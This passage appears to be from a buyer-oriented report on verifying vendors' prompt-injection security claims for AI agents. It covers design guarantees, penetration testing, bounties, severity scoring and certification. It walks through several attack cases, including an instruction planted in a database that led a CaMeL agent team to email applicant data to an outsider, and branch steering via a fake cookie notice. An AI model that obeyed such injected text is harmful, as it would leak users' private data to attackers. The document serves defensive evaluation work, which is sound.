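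Developers can limit the harm from injections by permanently removing every tool that an injection could use, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that an agent restricted in this way leaks only what it would leak if its model ignored all injected instructions. The proof assumes that the agent follows a plan fixed in advance and that each injection triggers a single tool call. It covers an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

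The comparison with an agent that ignores injections matters because users intend some disclosures. If a user has told the agent to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker can get the calendar just by asking. An injection therefore reveals extra information only if it extracts something else, such as a password-reset code.

The proof also depends on the surrounding software. For example, the software that displays the summary must not load remote images, because an image's address could carry the secret out. A buyer of a "read-only" assistant should ask for a list of every way data can leave it, including through links and images in what it displays.

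### Wording the claim

A design claim has to name the property it guarantees, the components it trusts, the policy it assumes and the attacks it leaves out. This is how the email assistant's vendor might fill in each part:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | Text in incoming mail cannot cause the assistant to send mail to an address outside the user's address book, unless the user approves that exact message and recipient |
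| Trusted components | The planner, the interpreter and its labels, the mail tool and the approval screen. The quarantined model is not trusted |
| Policy | Version 4 of the published rules, which customers cannot loosen. Data from a tool without a label counts as untrusted |
| Surroundings | Outsiders cannot add entries to the address book. Summaries load no remote images or links. The assistant does not pass work to other agents |
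| Outside the claim | False, altered or empty summaries; private mail sent to the wrong person within the address book; anything an attacker can infer from timing; messages that a deceived user approves |
| Refutation condition | One repeatable run, with these components and settings, in which an outsider's message leads to mail that the property forbids |

The entries for trusted components and surroundings can hide the main risk, as the assumptions in a Common Criteria evaluation can. For example, if an address book adds everyone who writes to the user, an attacker can get into it by sending a message. The vendor should state how the address book adds contacts, because a buyer can check this before signing.

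Advertising is more likely to omit the entry for attacks outside the claim than any other. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile email can still make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. A false summary could do more damage, such as by telling the user that the merger is off. Foerster and colleagues describe another such attack, which they call branch steering. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice gets the agent to click it, because the agent's plan already includes a step for dismissing such notices. The agent follows its plan exactly and still ends up on the attacker's site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes narrower permissions as a defense but does not resolve how to check the meaning of free-form text.

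Small changes in wording can also change what a vendor has promised. Microsoft states one policy as "untrusted data can never influence a consequential action". The FIDES paper describes a weaker policy, under which the quarantined model's yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email can decide whether the agent creates a calendar event. The email still influences the action, but only by affecting which of two options the agent takes.

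Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced an experimental release of FIDES for developers, describes one rule in two ways. It first says the agent cannot post a public comment while its context contains any untrusted text. Later it says the agent cannot post while its context contains private data. Under the second version, a stranger could still make the agent post any comment that revealed nothing private.

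### Refuting it with one counterexample

Refuting a measured rate takes a whole series of trials, but a single theft refutes a design claim, provided that the stated assumptions held.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a counterexample to the idea that a team of CaMeL agents is as secure as each member. A user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicants' database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. A coordinating agent pasted the result into its request to a third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the outsider. The team failed to keep the guarantee even though each agent had kept its own.

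The researchers fixed the design by making agents pass untrusted data through a separate channel that the receiving planner cannot see. They then tested both versions with 949 attacks on each of five models. The original let through 0.5% of attacks with GPT-4.1, 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and none with the other three models, so a vendor that tested only those three would have missed the flaw. The fixed version let none through. But zero in 949 is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.4%, and GPT-5.5 also scored zero without CaMeL. Such a score is weak evidence for a guarantee, so buyers need to see the argument for the guarantee, and ideally the code and a proof.

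Garby and colleagues found another gap in how CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. When the balance is high, the variable stays public, so CaMeL lets the program email "rich" to an outsider. Since only the planner writes programs, an attacker would presumably have to wait for it to write one like this by accident. But the example refutes any claim that CaMeL's current software catches every forbidden flow of data.

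Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose tracking rules come with a computer-checked proof. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks. A buyer would want to know whether those two broke the proven property, because a benchmark may count something else as a success. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with its policy checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none had broken the policy. Across their tests, the benchmark sometimes counted an attack as successful when the policy had blocked its tool call, or when the attack only produced a message that the policy allowed. The refutation condition should therefore refer to the guaranteed property, not to a benchmark's score.

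### Three objections

The first objection is that these designs make agents less useful. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, reply that the usual comparison is unfair because it requires the secure agent to finish without help, while the ordinary agent takes actions that a real product would ask its user to approve. They made FIDES's planner aware of the policies so that it could plan around them. Without human help, their agent completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and in the best case it needed about half as many approvals. This is a good answer for products that already ask for approval often. It does not help a user who wants to say "deal with whatever is in my inbox", because the agent would then have to take instructions from strangers.

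Badly written policies are a more serious problem. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and *SPA* (2026) notes that guarantees built from separate rules for each tool depend on every rule being correct and complete. In Microsoft's release of FIDES, data from a tool that the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public, so one omission can silently remove the protection. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse that default. It should, because a missing label would then block a task and somebody would notice. Vendors can also write and test the policies themselves instead of leaving them to each customer.

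The third objection, which Willison shares, is that users approve everything out of habit. Fewer requests should help, and so should more specific ones. Dongol shows that if the user approves use of the mail tool, an injected message can use up that approval before the intended reply goes out. If the user instead approves the exact reply, the attacker cannot substitute another message.

Reducing the number of approval requests can conflict with making them specific. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, which the user can approve once instead of approving ten actions. But if a stranger has hidden an eleventh task in that email, the single approval covers it too. Vendors should therefore also state what their guarantee still prevents when the user approves every request. For the assistant in the table, it prevents very little unless the vendor blocks unknown recipients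 outright.

### When to ask for a guarantee

Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. This is right when attackers can easily make many attempts and one success does serious harm. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a criminal who sends 10,000 messages can expect about ten thefts. A buyer whose agent can move money, send confidential files or change passwords should ask for a guarantee covering those actions, even if it means the agent completes fewer tasks.

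A measured rate is enough when the worst outcome is easy to notice and reverse, such as a mislabelled message. Microsoft itself advises developers to do without FIDES when an agent has no sensitive tools and can at worst give a wrong answer. That advice understates the risk when people act on the agent's answers, although FIDES wouldn't fix those answers. None of these designs guarantees that a summary is true, so a measured rate is the best a vendor can offer for that risk.

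Most buyers of an email assistant will need to ask for both a guarantee that strangers cannot make it send mail to new addresses and a measurement of how often strangers can corrupt its summaries. The vendor should also report how many tasks the assistant completes with the guarantee in force.

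## Reporting what outside testers found: lessons from penetration tests

A vendor's figures and guarantees are easier to believe if outsiders have tried to break the product, but buyers need to know how hard the outsiders tried. For decades, companies have hired people to try to break into their networks and websites, and the guidance on reporting these penetration tests applies to agents with only a few changes.

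### What testers agree on and write down

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* defines a penetration test as one in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. Testers often combine several weaknesses to gain more access than any single weakness would allow. A tester might send the email assistant one message that makes it save the tester's address as a contact, then a second that makes it send the merger file to that contact.

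Before the test, the tester and the client agree on rules of engagement. These list the systems to attack, the systems and methods that are off limits, the hours of testing, and what to do if the tester finds a real intruder. They also agree on what the tester will know and have access to at the start. In an outsider test, the tester may have little more than the target's network addresses, while in an insider test the tester might have an ordinary employee's access. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for companies that handle payment cards, recommends also agreeing on when the test is complete.

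The tester then writes a report. The council's outline has sections for scope, method, limitations such as restricted hours, a narrative of the test, and findings with their severity. The report should describe the steps that led to each break-in, so that the client can reproduce it and fix the flaw. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), another guide for testers, includes a chapter on reports on the grounds that a standard for the test alone would be "useless". According to that chapter, *Reporting*, a report should also include the attacks that failed, the skill and access an attacker would need, and how well the client's defences worked. Unless the report lists the failed attacks, a reader cannot tell the parts of a product that withstood attack from the parts that nobody tested.

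After the client fixes the flaws, the tester checks the fixes and adds the results to the report. Version 4.0 of the payment-card industry's security standard requires this retest for exploitable flaws, according to Darkpoint's *PCI DSS 4.0 Penetration Testing Requirements* (2026).

### The letter that buyers see

Buyers seldom receive the full report because it explains how to attack the product. NIST warns that such details would give an adversary a "blueprint and roadmap". Vendors usually offer an executive summary or an attestation letter instead. The summary describes the goals of the test, the overall result and the main weaknesses in a few pages. In the letter, which is often a single page, the testing firm confirms that it tested the product between certain dates and sometimes adds that no serious findings remain.

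A case study in the PCI guidance shows that such a letter could omit serious problems. A tester attacked a clothing retailer's websites, and the retailer fixed every high-severity and medium-severity finding within 90 days. The tester also found that the sites could be knocked offline and that a backup site had no intrusion prevention. The guidance calls these "serious issues for a retailer", but they did not affect card data. The retailer could therefore leave them unfixed and still get a clean report, and a letter saying that no high or medium findings remained would have been true.

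PTES advises testers to end their report "on a positive note", so even the full report may be worded diplomatically, and a vendor can quote the ending by itself. Vendors have good reason to withhold the steps of an attack that still works, but much less reason to withhold the scope, hours, limitations and number of findings, so buyers should ask for a summary that includes these. For a large purchase, a buyer can ask to read the whole report under a confidentiality agreement.

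### Why "no critical findings" means little

Suppose a competent tester would need 40 hours on average to find a serious flaw in the email assistant, and that each hour of searching is equally likely to reveal it. An eight-hour test would find the flaw about 18% of the time, and an 80-hour test about 86% of the time. Either test could end with a letter reporting no critical findings, but the shorter one usually would, even though the flaw was there. NIST notes that testers, unlike real attackers, have to work within set times.

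The agreed stopping point also matters, because a test that ends at the first serious success cannot show how many other ways in there are. In the retailer's case, both sides agreed that testing could stop once the tester had extracted data from a database or gained control of a server.

Skill and method can change the result as much as time can. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo, an outside tester, attacked GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in multi-turn conversations. A team that tried only single messages would have described a much safer model. The University of South Carolina requires its penetration testers to state their qualifications and explain their independence from the organisation they test. AI developers often disclose less. In VentureBeat's comparison of three developers, two named their outside testing organisations and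 the third gave only "400+ external testers". The number of testers doesn't show how much testing they did.

A product may also look more secure in a test than it is in normal use because the client prepared for the test. NIST warns that administrators sometimes tighten settings before a test and restore the old ones afterwards, and it recommends occasional unannounced tests. The maker of a hosted agent could do the same by running a stricter classifier during the test. Testers can reduce this risk by buying an ordinary account under another name, if the rules of engagement allow it.

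### A week-long bounty for Claude Sonnet 5

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a live bounty that the company ran with Gray Swan. For one week, red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking several companies' models. The table compares the card's account with what an outside firm might report about the imaginary email assistant.

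| Field | Email assistant, version 3.2 | Anthropic's bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Two, each with five years of experience attacking web applications and one year attacking agents | "Expert red-teamers"; number not given |
| Time | October 5 to 16, 2026; 160 hours in all | One week; hours not given |
| Pay | Fixed fee of $30,000, with no bonus for findings | Prizes for successful attacks; amounts not given |
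| Prior knowledge | An ordinary account and the public documentation | Models' identities hidden; other knowledge not given |
| Scope | Email messages; no attachments or calendar invitations | 11 new scenarios: four in tool use, four in coding, three in computer use |
| Settings | Default safeguards on | High reasoning effort; product safeguards off for Claude |
| Findings | 3 of 40 attacks forwarded private mail; the most reliable worked in 6 of 20 runs | 0.19% attack success; no severity ratings |
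| Repairs | Version 3.3 stopped two of the three | Not given |
| Retest | November 9, same testers, 20 runs of each attack and ten rewordings | Not given |

The card reports the test's scope and settings well. The PCI guidance likewise recommends stopping intrusion-prevention systems from interfering with a test, so the client learns how its services would hold up if that protection failed. Anthropic calls the results "a lower bound on the practical robustness of deployed systems" because its products add safeguards. That holds only for similar attackers working for about a week. A stronger team with a month might succeed more often even with the safeguards on.

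The 0.19% rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The text describes it as a share of "unique attacks", but the chart caption describes it as a share of all valid attempts. The two measures differ if testers submitted the same attack more than once. If the caption is right, testers must have made more than 1,300 attempts on the three computer-use scenarios alone, because even one success in fewer attempts would exceed the 0.07% that Anthropic reports for them. That is a substantial test, and Anthropic could have strengthened its claim by publishing the total.

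Each tester could also submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model. A tester who found a reliable attack after 100 failures would add one success and 100 failures to the count. The rate therefore measures how hard it was to find an attack, and a criminal who already had one might succeed far more often.

Anthropic could easily have added the number of testers, their hours and the prizes. Repairs are harder to report because a developer cannot patch a model against one attack at a time. But Anthropic could have rerun the successful attacks with its safeguards on and reported how many still worked, which would have given customers more information about the product they were buying.

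### Retesting an agent

NIST says that a retest can verify a repair only if it copies the original test exactly. With an agent, the tester also has to run each attack repeatedly. An attack that originally worked 20% of the time will fail on a single retry 80% of the time, even if the vendor has changed nothing. It has to fail 14 times in a row before the chance of getting that result from an unrepaired agent drops below 5%.

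The tester needs to repeat the original attack, but this is not enough, because the vendor may have trained a classifier to recognise the attack's exact text. The PCI guidance makes a similar point about websites, where a flaw on one page often means the same mistake exists on others. The tester should therefore also try new wordings and other routes, such as a calendar invitation instead of an email. The vendor should separately report the share of original attacks that no longer work and the share of variations that succeed.

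### Scoring the severity of a finding

Many testers rate findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The scorer records whether the attack works over the internet, how complex it is, and whether it needs an account or another person's help. The scorer then rates the harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and, in version 4.0, of other systems that the attack reaches. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or more are Critical.

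CVSS suits flaws that can be exploited predictably until somebody patches them. A prompt injection may work in one run out of 20, and CVSS has no input for that rate. The harm also depends on the agent's permissions, which a scorer can account for when rating the harm to a particular product but not when scoring the model alone.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has drafted a scoring system called AIVSS for agents. Version 0.8 starts with the CVSS score, B, and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

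> AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F/10) × T] × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include how freely the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, and whether it keeps memories between sessions. T is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

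In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal through conversation until it gives inaccurate answers. CVSS gives this 2.1, or Low, because the attack is complex and the harm limited. OWASP sets F at 6.5, T at 0.97 and M at 1:

> 2.1 + (7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97) ≈ 7.1

The same finding is now rated High. OWASP advises developers to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory when most of a score comes from the added part, because patching the flaw alone will barely lower the risk. This is sensible advice for prompt injection, and CVSS alone would not have led to it.

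The score is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. OWASP gave the assistant a full point for self-modification because it changed its own goal during the conversation. But OWASP's scoring guide reserves the full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Giving half a point instead lowers the overall score to 6.7, which is Medium. The CVSS score is also doubtful, because OWASP counted the attacker's side of the conversation as user interaction, which lowers the score. In CVSS, user interaction means action by someone other than the attacker.

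AIVSS also tends to produce high scores. If an agent's factors add up to 7.5 and the other inputs keep their default values, even the most trivial flaw scores about 7.3. All ten of OWASP's worked examples are rated High or Critical. But if the scorer rates the mitigations as strong, no flaw can score above 6.7, so a vendor that scores its own findings could remove every High rating with one generous judgement.

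OWASP warns against averaging the scores or reading anything into small differences within a severity band, and describes the 0.67 as provisional. The PCI guidance tells testers who use custom scores to show their reasoning, which here means publishing every input. A buyer will probably learn more from a plain sentence, such as "a stranger's email made the assistant forward a merger document in 6 of 20 runs", than from either score.

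### A reward that nobody claims

The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, meaning what someone would have to pay for a working attack. A vendor can gather evidence about this cost by offering a reward for such an attack. If nobody claims the reward for months, a working attack may cost more to find than the reward. Because the claim is stated in money, buyers can compare it across very different products, and it is refuted if even one person earns the reward.

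OpenAI has made an offer of this kind for jailbreaks. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), it promised $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five biological-safety questions. Testing ran from April 28 to July 27, 2026, and covered only the Codex Desktop application. A claim about prompt injection should also state the reward, testing period, product and condition for success.

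For an agent, the condition should include reliability, because somebody will almost certainly get a lucky success. The email assistant's vendor might publish this:

> For 90 days, we offered $20,000 to the first person to write a single email that made version 3.2 forward private mail to an outsider in at least eight of ten fresh runs. The 140 people who took part reported 2,600 hours of work in total. Nobody qualified for the reward.

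This does not prove that an attack costs more than $20,000. Suppose an attack on OpenAI's model would take 100 hours to find, and testers can earn $100 an hour elsewhere. The labour would cost $10,000, less than the $25,000 reward. But a tester who thinks they have a one-in-ten chance of winning would expect to earn $2,500 on average, which covers 25 hours of work, so every tester might reasonably give up before finding the attack.

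Low participation weakens the evidence further. OpenAI accepted applications only from people with relevant experience, which may improve the attempts but reduces their number. An unclaimed reward is very weak evidence if only five people tried for it over a weekend, so the vendor should publish how many people took part and how many hours they spent, as in the example.

People who find an attack may sell it elsewhere or use it. 0DIN, a separate bounty programme for AI systems, says it already had 11 jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 when one made headlines. For the email assistant, early news of a merger could be worth far more than $20,000 to a dishonest trader. A reward is therefore better evidence about hobbyists and professional testers than about criminals with a valuable target.

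A vendor and an outside tester may disagree about whether an attack counts. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. A vendor that offers a reward for successful attacks and judges the claims itself saves money by rejecting them. It should publish the rules beforehand, let an outsider judge the claims and have a third party hold the reward money.

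Rewards that people do claim can be just as informative. The $40,000 in prizes at Gray Swan's public competition comes to less than $5 for each of the 8,648 successful attacks. That figure is not a market price, because participants may also have competed for reputation or fun, but it suggests that attacks on the 13 models as a group were cheap. A vendor that wants a better estimate for its own product can start with a small reward and raise it until someone submits a working attack.

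## Having the claim checked, kept current and enforced

A hired tester or an unclaimed reward gives buyers evidence about one version of a product over a few weeks or months. Buyers also need somebody to confirm that the vendor reported the evidence accurately, repeat the test when the product changes, and punish false claims. No single organisation does all of this for AI agents.

### Who can check a claim about an agent

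The vendor can check its own product most often and most cheaply, because it has the logs and scenarios and can rerun a test the evening before a release. But buyers have little reason to trust its results unless it publishes enough for an outsider to repeat the test. A paid laboratory can repeat it, within the scope and budget the vendor sets.

Government institutes don't depend on vendors' fees. CAISI found that new attacks worked far better than existing ones on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent, which a vendor would have had little reason to look for. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. However, both institutes choose what they test, mostly leading models, and neither offers a certificate that a vendor, such as the maker of an email assistant, could apply for.

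The US government has adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October it helped NIST, NSA and CISA write *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents, such as retaining evidence and notifying the government.

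That document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. If a stranger's email makes the assistant forward the merger file, an adversary directed the action, so the theft doesn't count. A vendor could therefore truthfully report "no control incidents" after a successful prompt injection.

NIST's wider work on agents has so far produced shared vocabulary but no test that a product can pass. The initiative it launched in February covers interoperability, identity and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says the initiative also covers methods for testing agents' security, and expects the results to influence procurement. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second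 post in a NIST series, addresses identity and was published in October.

The output most useful for security claims is a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and other AI systems, which NIST (2026) released on November 9 for comment by December 18. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model has to state the same things, so the final version could give vendors standard terms for them.

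In July, NIST also announced an evaluation platform that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A similar platform for prompt injection would be valuable because developers cannot train on data they don't have.

For some buyers, a regulator may check whether they looked at the evidence. The US bank supervisor's framework for examiners, OCC (2026), covers vendor risk, testing and independent challenge. A bank that buys the email assistant might have to show an examiner why it trusted the vendor's figures.

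### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

Vendors can already buy a certification called AIUC-1, which the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. It covers prompt injection and unauthorised actions and has more than 50 controls, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC tests the agent every quarter by attacking it and issues the certificate, while an outside firm gathers audit evidence and writes the report. Schellman (2026), which became the first such firm in February, says the tests use thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. BSI, the British standards company, also audits operational controls for the scheme.

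Buyers can look for the certificate in the public STAR registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which in June began letting certified companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that in October the American accountants' institute (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

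A registry mark doesn't include the attacker, the number of attempts or the success rate. Two assistants could both have the mark even if one leaks private mail ten times as often as the other. Zeltser adds that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

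AIUC seems to agree about scope. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a configured agent has appropriate controls. It wants assessments to specify much the same items as a security claim, from the model version to the points of human approval. A buyer should therefore ask for the report on which the mark is based.

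### Flaws that certification missed

In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced a flaw called ROCA in chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips generated RSA keys, which are secure only if nobody can work out the two secret prime numbers behind each public key. Infineon's software chose primes that followed a pattern, which made them faster to generate but also much easier to work out. For a common key length, an attacker could calculate the private key from the public key alone in at most about 100 years on a single processor core, or in days or weeks on thousands of rented cores.

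Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the affected chips. Devices with the flaw had held both FIPS and Common Criteria certificates since at least 2012.

The flawed keys signed and decrypted correctly, so a test that compared the chip's outputs with the right answers would have found nothing wrong. The method for choosing primes was also proprietary, so outside mathematicians could not see it. The researchers noticed the pattern by studying large numbers of keys. The evaluators apparently did not do this, or did not recognise the pattern.

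EUCLEAK, a side-channel flaw in another part of Infineon's software, is harder to excuse because smart-card evaluations under Common Criteria test for such flaws at length. Side-channel attacks extract secrets from a chip's timing or electromagnetic emissions. This flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations before Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, used it to copy the secret key from a YubiKey login device.

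Each time the YubiKey signs a login request, it picks a new random number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the private key. The chip computes the number's inverse, and the time each step takes depends on the number. As a countermeasure, Infineon had the chip first multiply the number by a random 32-bit mask. Roche recovered the masked number from the chip's emissions, which left only about 4.3 billion masks to try. The measurements took a few minutes with the device open, and the calculation took about a day.

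The leak came from the Extended Euclidean Algorithm. Researchers had broken a binary variant of it before, but Roche believes nobody had shown a side-channel attack on the ordinary version. Evaluators working from known attacks would therefore have had little reason to suspect the ordinary version, and the mask may have reassured them.

Roche (2025), in a talk also called *EUCLEAK*, counts 77 certification reports and 27 shorter maintenance reports across four chip families. The chips shared the vulnerable code and the evaluators probably shared methods, so these evaluations gave less assurance than 77 independent searches would have. Agent certification could fail in the same way if a certifier runs the same kinds of attack every quarter, because each round would miss the same weakness.

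Certification still helped. EUCLEAK requires physical access, expensive equipment and unusual skill. The flaw contradicts any claim that the chips resist the strongest physical attackers, but it doesn't help a remote attacker. Roche advises people to keep using the affected keys because they protect against phishing, a much more common attack. Public certification records also helped Roche list the affected chip families.

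Buyers need to read those records carefully after a flaw becomes public. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, an account of reproducing EUCLEAK for a client, Kondziela (2025) says Infineon patched the flaw quickly. Roche's slides list fixed software for three of the four families but none for the oldest. They also show 12 new certificates and label nine of the chips "Vulnerable ECC Library". The label doesn't show whether those certificates cover or exclude the library, so a buyer has to check the library version as well as the certificate's date.

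### When the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator

The laboratories that missed EUCLEAK were accredited and independent, so an evaluation can fail without a conflict of interest. But a conflict can make a weak evaluation more likely. Under AIUC-1, the vendor chooses its auditor. Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business, and that this has already encouraged promises of "fast and easy" audits in an older scheme. AIUC itself has more potential conflicts, because it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance on agents that pass. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

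AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they would pay for insured losses on the agents they certify. That answer is reasonable if the payouts could be large compared with the certification fees. It is weaker for a customer that buys the certificate without the insurance, or whose policy excludes the losses that matter most.

A certifier can also skip the checks it promises. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it recertified every holder each year. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The company paid $200,000 to settle. The economist Benjamin Edelman had earlier found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A lenient seal attracts the companies that most need to look respectable,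 so Anderson's market for lemons can persist even when products are certified.

The usual remedy is accreditation, in which an outside body confirms that the evaluator is competent and independent. AIUC accredits its own auditors, whereas separate bodies accredit auditors for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. AIUC-1 does bar firms from both preparing a client for an audit and conducting it, according to a consultant's listing on AWS. Accreditation and impartiality rules exclude incompetent firms and the most obvious conflicts of interest, but vendors can still choose the most lenient accredited firm.

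Random assignment prevents this shopping, and the evidence for it is unusually good. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team rechecked a sample of the readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and those factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself.

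For agents, a registry could collect the fees, assign a tester from an approved pool and have another tester repeat a tenth of the scenarios. Few firms are good at attacking agents, so the pool would be small at first, and some testers in it would already have the vendor as a client. Even with a pool of four, having the registry assign the tester would stop a vendor from hiring the same friendly firm every year.

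### Publishing the test plan first

Antivirus companies argued for years about unfair tests before they agreed on rules for testers. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testers, adopted a testing protocol in 2018. Before a test begins, a tester following the protocol publishes a plan for choosing samples, configuring the products and handling fees. It also notifies the vendors whose products it will test, and they can comment on the plan. Once the test is done, participating vendors can examine and dispute their results before publication. AMTSO then reports whether the tester followed the protocol, but doesn't judge whether the results are right.

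The protocol would have settled some open questions about agents. For example, when Anthropic ran rivals' models through their public endpoints, it could not say which safeguards were on. Under rules like AMTSO's, each rival would have received the test plan in advance and could have stated its configuration. A published plan also prevents a vendor from paying for five tests and publishing only the best result, provided that a registry lists every test that starts.

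The plan should give a period of several months and leave the exact days open, to keep vendors from tightening their safeguards just for the test. The body that writes the rules also needs members other than vendors. In 2018, the testing firm NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three security companies, alleging that they had conspired to shut out testers who did not follow AMTSO's protocol. NSS Labs later dropped the case. Buyers would still have more trust in a protocol for agents if customers and independent researchers held some of the votes.

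### When a claim should lapse

A year-long certificate is a poor fit for an agent whose vendor can replace the model overnight. AIUC-1 partly addresses this with quarterly tests between annual audits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* call for an independent audit at least every 12 months and further assessments after significant changes. A European standard from ETSI goes further. It requires organisations to rerun their evaluations and treat a major update as a new release for security purposes, according to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*.

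For the email assistant, the rules could look like this:

| Event | What lapses | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, including one that only answers as a fallback | Every measured rate | A full re-evaluation with new attacks |
| A new system prompt or safeguard | Every rate measured with the old one | All the old scenarios, plus new attacks aimed at the change |
| A new tool, permission or source of content | Rates for tasks that could use it, and any design guarantee that depends on the list of tools | New scenarios, and a fresh check of the guarantee |
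| A published attack that breaks more scenarios than the claim allows | The whole claim | A repair, then a retest with variations of the attack |
| Three months since the last adaptive test | The measured rates | New attacks, even if the product has not changed |

The last row is necessary because attackers improve even when the product doesn't change. A design guarantee needs no fixed date, since it holds until somebody changes an assumption or finds a counterexample. Three months is a judgement rather than a measured value, but it matches AIUC's testing schedule and how often developers now replace their models.

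The hardest choice is between a full re-evaluation and a delta test, which covers only what changed. AIUC prefers a delta test when the assessor can demonstrate which parts of the system the change did not affect. This is possible for the ordinary software around the model. If the vendor changes how the assistant displays summaries, for example, an engineer can show that the check on outgoing addresses still runs. Such a demonstration is rarely possible for the model itself, because nobody can show that retraining it on calendar tasks left its response to hostile email unchanged.

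A delta test also has to be large enough to detect a change. Suppose version 3.2 leaked mail in 2% of scenarios and version 3.3 leaks it in 10%. If a tester tries 20 randomly chosen scenarios and requires no leaks, the worse version passes about 12% of the time. If the tester tries 100 and allows two leaks, it passes about 0.2% of the time. If the leak rate were still 2%, either test would wrongly fail the new version about a third of the time, so the larger test misses far fewer bad updates without raising more false alarms.

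Rerunning the old scenarios costs little once automated, so vendors should repeat all of them after any change to the model, prompt or safeguards. A full re-evaluation is expensive because the vendor must also pay people to invent attacks against the new version, so it could reserve that work for new models and the quarterly deadline. Until the new results are ready, the vendor should label the old figures with the old version number and the word "lapsed".

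### What makes a false claim costly

In the US, the FTC can act against deceptive advertising, including advertising aimed at businesses. An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If an ad says "tests prove" a claim, the advertiser must have tests that prove it. The FTC doesn't have to show that the advertiser meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC's 2025 case against Workado concerned a figure much like an attack success rate. Workado advertised that its program could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the developers had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic writing and that independent testing on general text found an accuracy of 53%. The settlement forbids the company to make claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence. An agent vendor would run a similar risk if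 it measured resistance to old, static attacks but advertised resistance to attackers in general.

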